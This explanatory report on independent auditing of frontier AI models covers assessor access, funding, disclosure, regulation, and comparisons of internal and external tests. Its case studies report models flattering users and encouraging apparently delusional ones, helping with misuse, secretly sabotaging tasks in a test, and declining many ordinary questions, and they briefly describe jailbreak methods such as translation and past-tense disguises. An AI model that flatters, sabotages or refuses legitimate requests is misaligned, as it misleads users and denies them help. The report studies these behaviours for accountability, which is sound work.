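Most criticism has focused on OpenAI, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors but thought it fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

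OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's view that public reports from independent assessors would show people more clearly how developers manage risks. These are reasonable arguments for starting with a pilot, but they don't explain why Altman promised more in September.

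Goodfire sells tools for interpreting the inner workings of models, and its main audience at OpenAI will be OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an assessor that the developer might buy has a conflict of interest that a report should disclose. Goodfire's work could still make OpenAI's models safer, but it provides less independent assurance than the other three assessments.

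### The dismissals at OpenAI

In late September or early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during the Hugging Face investigation. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three accused OpenAI of using pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.

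OpenAI says all three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. Its statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, alleged a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed. The company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and repeated its commitment to outside assessors. It didn't say what the breach was, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. The new agreements with METR and three other organisations show only that OpenAI didn't cut off METR, as Balesni had feared it would.

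The dispute matters to auditors whichever side is right. METR learned some of what it knows about Anthropic by questioning employees, and the three researchers warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. An OpenAI employee who notices an error in a risk report now has to guess whether she could be fired for telling an auditor. Clear written rules would help. People on OpenAI's list of approved employees know that they may talk, but the person who knows about the problem may not be on it.

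### Who funds the auditors

METR is funded mainly by donations. It lists among its supporters the Audacious Project, a funding initiative based at TED, several foundations and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It doesn't take money from AI companies or accept donations from employees of the leading developers, but it uses large amounts of free computing from these companies. This computing has a cash value, as the $400,000 of credits for the Hugging Face investigation shows, but it is a weaker tie than a fee because METR can't pay salaries with it.

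Refusing fees makes it harder for auditors to hire. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, has explained that the safety arguments METR checks increasingly depend on the details of how developers trained their models. METR therefore needs people who might otherwise work for the developers, and has to compete on pay. An auditor that can't match developers' salaries may lose the expertise it needs to use its access, even if it stays independent.

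METR's website lists about 25 technical staff apart from its leaders. The six people at Anthropic equal about a quarter of that number. METR has also agreed to assess OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and it maintains the tasks behind its time horizons. In early 2026 it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at the same time, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR was hiring more researchers at the time of its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), but a team of this size can't work inside every leading developer.

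Donations can also create dependence. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress and runs benchmarks, lists in *Support us* more than $34 million from one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, since March 2025, including $22.7 million in October 2026. A donor has less to gain from a flattering result than a developer does, but it can influence which questions an organisation studies. An auditor with one main donor could also shrink quickly if that donor changed its priorities.

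Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors, so that no developer could hire its own. Each company would contribute in proportion to its spending, for example 0.05% of its capital expenditure on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels, that would be roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderate-assurance audit would cost at least about $1 million, so even a $10 million contribution would pay for up to ten a year.

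The fund resembles two of the four changes made in Gujarat, outside selection of auditors and payment from a common pool. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel for assessors to report interference. The plan doesn't include unannounced checks on the assessors' work, although such checks may have been what made the Gujarat auditors careful. Companies would also have to accept assessors they hadn't chosen, and judging by the 2026 agreements, they would probably resist.

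### Who is left out

Money and access also determine which countries can audit AI models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve evaluation projects concerning Africa and the three joint tests that the international network of government institutes had published. It distinguishes design authority, which is the power to decide what to test and how, from infrastructure authority, which is control over the computing, data, money and model access that the test needs.

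Projects that designed their own tests but relied on others for infrastructure were at most partly independent. In other projects, African researchers often supplied data, translations or tasks for evaluations that outsiders had designed. Adan and colleagues cite an estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have adequate computing power. Computing credits from a developer help, but the developer can withdraw them, and researchers who depend on them may hesitate to publish unflattering results.

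Kenya's role in the international network shows that a country can take part in a test without controlling it. In the 2025 test of AI agents, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated and scored material in Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models itself, so the country may be unable to repeat the test when a new model comes out. This matters most for judgements about harm, because a team in London may not know which scams are common in Nairobi, and its automated grader may not detect them.

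A developer can close the accounts of independent researchers who probe its models without an agreement, or threaten them with legal action. Some researchers have called for a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish good-faith testing. Such a promise would place little burden on companies and would allow testing by people developers would not think to invite.

### What a report should disclose

Readers can allow for a conflict of interest only if they know about it. In *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Reuel and colleagues proposed a standard format for disclosing six kinds of information about the circumstances of an audit. They also scored 20 reports on advanced AI systems from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside organisations. A report got 2 points for describing an item comprehensively, 1 for minimal information and 0 for none.

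| Item | What the health chatbot's auditor would disclose | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | The doctors' qualifications and experience | 0.75 |
| Scope | Which claim and version she tested, and what would make the result outdated | 1.25 |
| Method | The rubric, the choice of questions and the rule for disputed answers | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | Black-box access, the sample of real questions, her time and budget | 0.35 |
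| Integrity | Who chose her, who paid her and on what terms | 0.15 |
| Review | Who checked her work, and how to report an error | 1.10 |

The averages for access and integrity are low because most reports left these items out. Thirteen of the 20 contained nothing about access or resources, and 17 contained nothing about how the auditors were chosen and paid. None of the sample's seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute or its partners got a point for integrity. The three reports that did came from developers.

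The scores measure how much a report discloses, so a high score is no evidence that the evaluation was sound. A report could get full marks for review by stating that it had no outside review and explaining why, which seems right for a disclosure standard. Auditors can't always meet the standard in full, because some contracts forbid them to reveal the terms. In that case, they could at least disclose that a contract exists and which subjects it restricts.

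Even a well-meaning organisation may leave out information that readers need. In January 2025, Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open about OpenAI's role in FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of its problems and solutions, but some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known this. The arrangement didn't make OpenAI's scores wrong, but anyone comparing them with a rival's needed to know about it.

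Practice has improved since the 20 reports came out. METR now commits to disclosing any conflict of interest it can't remove. Its four-company report opens with a statement that the companies made no redactions important to its conclusions beyond those noted in the text. Transluce plans to document its conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that covers evaluators' independence, access and openness. METR staff helped write the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). It is normal for auditors in a young profession to set their own standards, but it would be better if people who rely on the reports also had a say.

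### Laws in force, bills and pledges

Developers have promised more external auditing than the law requires. The European Union has gone furthest towards requiring it. Its AI Act, which is in force, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate and adversarially test them, but doesn't require outsiders to do this. Companies can sign the accompanying Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act. The Code includes external evaluation and, Koivula and Tlaie note, specifies when independent assessments are required.

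Companies that sign the code commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks. They are exempt if the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if they looked early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but companies that don't sign must still show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

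California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could comply by saying so. The act protects certain safety employees who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. It does not list private auditors such as METR, so it offers little protection to an employee punished for talking to one.

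New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but it has not taken effect, and its main duties are due to begin on 1 January 2027. Like California's act, it relies on published safety plans and reports of serious incidents. As signed, neither state's law requires a developer to hire an outside auditor. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill and imposes no duties.

State governments can also act after something has gone wrong. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 and described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro. A court can order a company to hand over documents, which private auditors cannot do.

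In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge that Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists four layers of oversight: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

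The companies have since agreed dates for some of these steps. According to the White House statement reported by CNA (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

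The accord lets each company choose its own auditor instead of having the government appoint a common one. It doesn't prescribe a testing method, and the companies will meet to develop the standards themselves. OpenAI already counts its four embedded assessments towards its commitments, although one lasts six weeks and another mainly serves its own researchers. A company could probably meet the December deadline by hiring a firm to examine a single safeguard. Its terms with that auditor would be much like those of a Gujarat factory before 2009, except that no regulator would be expecting the report.

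## How external audits and internal evaluations compare

The White House accord calls for each company to have an internal team as well as an external auditor. Internal evaluators work for the company that built the model and can test it throughout training. External auditors usually have less access to the model, and get it later, but they have less to gain from a good result.

| | Internal evaluation | External audit |
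|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To decide how to train the model, whether to release it and with which safeguards | To check a claim or find missed faults, on behalf of people outside the company |
| Timing | From early in training until long after release | Usually days or weeks with a near-final model, or after release |
| Access | Almost anything the company has | What the developer grants, most often an interface to the model |
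| Knowledge of the system | Deep, including training data and failed experiments | Shallower, but often with experience of several companies' models |
| Choice of tests | The company's, guided by its safety policy | The auditor's, within a scope the developer has usually agreed to |
| Number of tests | Very large, with repeats for each version | Smaller, because time and money are short |
| Who scores | Staff, paid experts and automated graders, often the company's own models | The auditor's staff, outside experts and automated graders |
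| Incentives | To find faults before customers do, but also to launch on time and look safe | To protect a reputation for rigour, but also to keep the developer's goodwill |
| What readers see | A selection in the system card | The auditor's findings, often after the developer's review |

Early testing makes faults easier to fix. Suppose the health chatbot's developer tests each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training). If the rate of harmful answers doubles between two checkpoints, the team can look at what the model learned in between and undo it. An auditor who tests the finished chatbot can report that 1.5% of its answers are harmful, but she probably can't tell why.

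Frequent testing also makes it easy to pick a flattering result by accident. Suppose the developer tests 20 checkpoints on 600 fresh questions each, and each checkpoint's true rate of harmful answers is 1.5%. There is about a 90% chance that at least one will give fewer than 6 harmful answers by luck and appear to meet the developer's 1% claim. If the company releases that version and quotes its score, the score will understate the true rate, even though nobody has cheated. An auditor who tests the chosen version with her own new questions avoids this bias.

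### The developers' case for testing their own models

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace" internal safety processes, because internal teams know their systems and how they built them. It adds that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure work, that their methods vary in quality, and that their results are hard to compare without common technical standards.

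External auditors also have trouble keeping up with new releases. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. An audit as long as Apollo Research's four-month pilot at OpenAI would take longer than that. Internal teams can test each update as it arrives, whereas Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments covered a single point in time and that companies frequently updated their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess the risk.

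The argument that insiders evaluate models better because they know more is partly circular. Outsiders know less because developers show them less, and the Forum itself recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need. Deeper access would close some of the gap, but outsiders would still depend on insiders to some extent. For example, METR knew to ask whether training had penalised a model for writing about deception, but it relied on Anthropic to know which records to search.

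### The case against companies grading themselves

Brundage and colleagues argue that internal evaluations tend to fall short because developers can't foresee every way their systems might cause harm, and close-knit teams may stop voicing doubts. Developers also want to release quickly and beat competitors, so managers may press safety staff to narrow a test or approve a model early. Brundage and colleagues cite the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

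These pressures can affect what a company publishes even if it doesn't lie. METR thought the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report understated how much the company's research had sped up, although Anthropic had shown METR the data behind that judgement.

Developers also choose how to run the benchmarks they report. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug fixing, OpenAI has reported scores on 477 of the 500 tasks, while Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models. If a model solved 382 of the 477 tasks and none of the other 23, it would score 80% on the smaller set and 76% on the full one. There may be good technical reasons for leaving tasks out, but readers comparing the two companies' scores may mistake a difference in method for a difference in ability. One outside organisation that ran every model in the same way would avoid this.

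A company can have a commercial reason to test its own models strictly, because a fault that customers discover can cost far more than one found in testing. It has less reason to publish everything it finds. External auditors are therefore probably more useful for checking what a company reports than for persuading it to test, at least where a fault would embarrass it.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

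In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI (2025) reports its own tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its models' filters so that the other could finish its tests. Newer models have since replaced all six, but the exercise is still one of the clearest records of how a developer's tests work on someone else's model.

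For its main test, Anthropic had a version of Claude play the user and simulate the setting in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Claude Opus 4 then scored the transcripts without being told which model it was judging. Overall, o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with obvious misuse, such as planning an attack on a sports event. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering users too readily. In the worst cases, models encouraged users who seemed to be delusional.

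The test setup explains several of the differences between the models. Anthropic ran most of its tests in a text-only harness built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of transcripts. In another test, an agent had to complete an ordinary task while secretly carrying out a harmful one. The Claude models succeeded much more often, but Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the gap to their own test infrastructure, which didn't preserve a model's hidden reasoning between turns. The harness therefore probably made OpenAI's models look less capable of sabotage than they were.

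To test whether a user could talk a model out of its instructions, OpenAI replayed conversations that people had written while attacking OpenAI's own models. The Claude models did very well, slightly better than o3, but the results may overstate their resistance because nobody had searched for their particular weaknesses.

The same company could also get different results from two different tests. Anthropic tried a second AI investigator, which held many short conversations instead of a few long ones and examined each model 50 times. In that test, o3 was no better than the Claude 4 models. Anthropic's incentives were the same in both tests, so the different result most likely came from the method.

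OpenAI tested the models with 60 requests that its policies prohibit, each disguised in about 20 ways, for instance by translating it or asking how people did the thing "in the past". An automated grader rated the Claude models slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff then read a large selection of the errors and concluded that most of the gap came from the grader. In one case, a landlord asked how to turn away families, elderly people and people with disabilities without saying so. Sonnet 4 refused bluntly, which the grader marked as a success. Opus 4 listed only lawful criteria that apply equally to all tenants, such as credit history, which the grader marked as a failure.

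People also had to decide how to weigh refusals against wrong answers. On factual questions without internet access, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 attempted far more questions and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Suppose one model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 15 right, while another answers 90 and gets 45 right. Both are right half the time when they answer, but the second gives three times as many correct answers and three times as many false ones. A student who can check the answers in a textbook might prefer the second model, but a patient asking about a dose should probably prefer the first.

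The effect of **incentives** is harder to isolate. Each company could gain by making its rival look bad, but each knew that the rival was about to publish results on its models. They exchanged findings before release to avoid serious misunderstandings. Both published results that didn't favour themselves, and OpenAI's manual review removed most of its lead on the jailbreak test. This is some evidence of good faith, though the companies still chose which tests to run. Measuring the effect of incentives would require both companies to run the same test on the same model with the same harness, which they didn't do in this exercise.

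OpenAI said Anthropic's results largely matched its own internal findings, and that it valued the tests on unusual subjects, such as whether a model would report wrongdoing to outsiders. Bowman and colleagues expected joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's work because they take a lot of organising and the testers don't know the other company's models well. They thought publishing test materials for anyone to use might be easier to scale up.

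### Epoch AI's re-test of o3

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, when most rival models scored around 2%. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*, Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, published its own score for the released model on 18 April 2025, which was closer to 10%. If o3 had solved 30 of 300 problems, the 95% Wilson interval would be about 7% to 14%, so chance can't explain the gap.

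Both the model and the test had changed between the two results. OpenAI had tested a pre-release version of o3. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that the results may also differ because OpenAI used a more powerful harness, allowed more computing time, or ran the model on different problems. Epoch's setup gave the model a Python tool limited to 30 seconds per call on ordinary hardware. These differences in setup would have produced a gap even if OpenAI had no interest in a high score.

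Incentives probably affected which number people remembered. OpenAI's announcement showed two scores for o3, one of 10% or less and one above 25%, and the higher one became the headline. That score was a reasonable measure of what the model could do at its best. Epoch's figure was a better guide for customers, who would be using the released version with ordinary resources.

OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and owned its 300 core problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train its models on the material. As a safeguard, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. A model that solved 25% of the other problems should solve about 12 or 13 of these. Solving only 3 would suggest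 that it had seen the other answers, while solving 9 could easily be bad luck. The gap between the announced score and the re-test isn't evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, because the differences in setup are enough to explain it.

Human scoring played little part, since a program checks the final answers. But people wrote the problems and the answer key, and in June 2026 Epoch AI released an update that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. If a similar share of the 2025 problems had wrong answers in the key, a model could have scored at most about 58%, and OpenAI's and Epoch's figures for o3 would both have been too low. Such errors wouldn't by themselves explain why OpenAI's figure was so much higher.

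### What government institutes found before release

Brundage and colleagues write that testing by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation revealed safety problems that developers fixed before release. They don't describe the problems there or say how many there were. The UK institute's work on OpenAI's safeguards gives a more detailed picture, because the developer and the institute both tested whether someone could get past the same protections against hacking.

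The institute's experts found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 that OpenAI's automated search had missed. Much of the difference came from the method and the experts' skill, since people can change their approach as they learn what the safeguards block.

Incentives probably explain little of this difference. OpenAI had invited the institute, wanted to find the weaknesses before criminals did, and worked to block each attack before launch. Incentives may matter more for what the public learns. People hear about faults mainly when a developer or an institute chooses to describe them, and a developer that declined to fix one would have little reason to mention it. The published cases show that pre-release testing can lead to repairs, but not how often.

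After a developer repairs a fault, the evidence that the repair works often comes from internal evaluations again, as it largely did when a misconfigured version of GPT-5.5 spoiled the institute's final check. An institute that finds a fault also needs enough time and the right version of the model to test the repair.

### Which risks each side covers

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares what developers and outsiders publish on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. It covers 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from outsiders, 17 came entirely from developers, and 20 came from developers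 who tested their own models alongside other companies' models.

Annotators scored how much detail each report gave on a subject, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for enough detail to understand the result properly. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of the gap comes from how the researchers collected the sources. They found outside evaluations by searching for papers and leaderboards on these subjects, so those sources would rarely score 0, while a system card scored 0 on any subject it skipped. The scores also measure detail rather than quality, so a thorough description of a poor test could earn a 3. Even so, the gap is large and appeared in all seven subjects.

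Developers reported most consistently on sensitive content. One interviewee explained that companies worry about their reputation and already include toxic output in their risk management. Another said that developers often evaluate social impact only if doing so helps to sell the product, directly affects the business or is required by law.

The average score for reporting on environmental costs fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the same quarter of 2025. Developers had measured these costs before, so technical difficulty is unlikely to be the only cause. One interviewee said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies didn't want to look bad. Reuel and colleagues also describe a decline in reporting on bias, but it is less steady. The bias score fell to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and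 rose to 1.09 in the next.

Outsiders can measure a model's bias by questioning it, but they can't find out how much electricity its training used or what the company paid its content moderators unless the company tells them. Only 15 of the 186 developers' reports (8%) mentioned the conditions of data and moderation workers, and outsiders had published almost nothing on the subject. Outsiders also concentrated on American models, followed by Chinese ones, so a less popular model may get little attention from anyone except its developer.

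Reuel and colleagues left out joint tests by organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute, because those tests cover other subjects, such as biological weapons. On these more extreme dangers, companies and outside testers mostly examine the same things. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and hacking, to supplement the tests required by its own safety policy. The outside tests give the company a second opinion on risks it already monitors, but they are less likely to uncover risks its policy leaves out.

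Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments also paid comparatively little attention to how companies make decisions, to their safety culture and to the controls around a model. Company policies only partly covered harms that develop through people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence and the encouragement of self-harm, and the laws in California and New York didn't cover them at all. An auditor looking for subjects that developers neglect might therefore start with these harms.

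### Internal audit functions

A company can make its own checks more independent by separating the people who check from the people who build. Large companies in other industries have an internal audit function, a team whose head reports to the board instead of to the managers it examines. Gomez and colleagues trace the profession back to the 1930s and note that it is now standard in listed companies and banks. Internal auditors at an AI developer might check that the safety team tested the version the company released, or that a worrying result reached the person who approved the launch. They wouldn't necessarily test the models themselves.

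Gomez and colleagues describe three levels that such a team could examine. The first is the model itself, where the team could check whether tests for dangerous abilities are valid. The second is the systems around the model, such as access controls and misuse monitoring. The third is governance, such as who can delay a release. Reviews of models give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they go out of date fastest and need the rarest experts. Reviews of governance cost less and stay valid longer, because a company changes its committees less often than its models.

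The company must also decide who does the work. Its own employees can see the most sensitive information with the least risk of a leak, but people may doubt their independence. An outside firm looks more independent, but the company may not want to show it everything. Gomez and colleagues favour having an internal chief auditor hire outside specialists and give them different levels of access. They suggest that auditors could study the most sensitive material in a controlled room or for a limited time.

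The EU's code of practice requires the companies that sign it to make someone responsible for checking their management of systemic risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. It doesn't specify whether insiders or outsiders do the checking. The internal teams that six companies have promised to set up by the end of December 2026 could become audit functions of this kind, depending on whom they report to. A team that reports to the executive in charge of the next launch would have the same conflict of interest as the staff it checks.

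Reporting to the board doesn't entirely remove the conflict. The auditors still work for the company, and the directors may want the launch as much as the managers do. Gomez and colleagues also cite concerns that it is hard to keep auditors independent in fast-moving companies run by their founders. Internal auditors can tell directors that a safety process has failed, but because the findings go to the board, the public may never see them. Outsiders who want to know whether a published claim is true still need another source.

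### Outsiders who check internal tests

Outsiders can check the developer's tests instead of designing their own. The Frontier Model Forum calls this confirmation and divides it into replication, methodology review and holistic review. For the health chatbot, an auditor doing a replication would rerun the developer's questions to see whether she got the same rate of harmful answers. In a methodology review, she would ask whether the questions resembled those of real patients and whether the rubric defined harm sensibly. In a holistic review, she would ask whether a rate below 1% justified releasing the chatbot.

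Each type of check can miss something that another would find. Replication can reveal a coding error or a score that depends on the exact wording of a prompt, but it may repeat a badly designed test without exposing the flaw. It needs a nearly identical version of the model and the original prompts and rubrics, which the Forum says are often hard to obtain. A methodology review can expose bad design but not mistakes in running the test. A holistic review can find gaps in the argument, but it relies on documents that describe how the safeguards should work.

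After the methodology review of gpt-oss, OpenAI published which of the reviewers' recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Readers could therefore see what the reviewers had wanted to change, which is seldom possible when a company reports only the final result of its own tests.

Replication is also expensive, so the Forum suggests concentrating on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold, where an error would matter most. But if the company can predict which results an auditor will check, it can take more care over those. Also replicating some results at random would help, as the surprise checks on a fifth of the pollution readings did in Gujarat. Suppose a company publishes 50 test results and 5 of them are wrong. An auditor who reruns 5 at random has a 42% chance of picking at least one wrong result, and one who reruns 10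 has a 69% chance.
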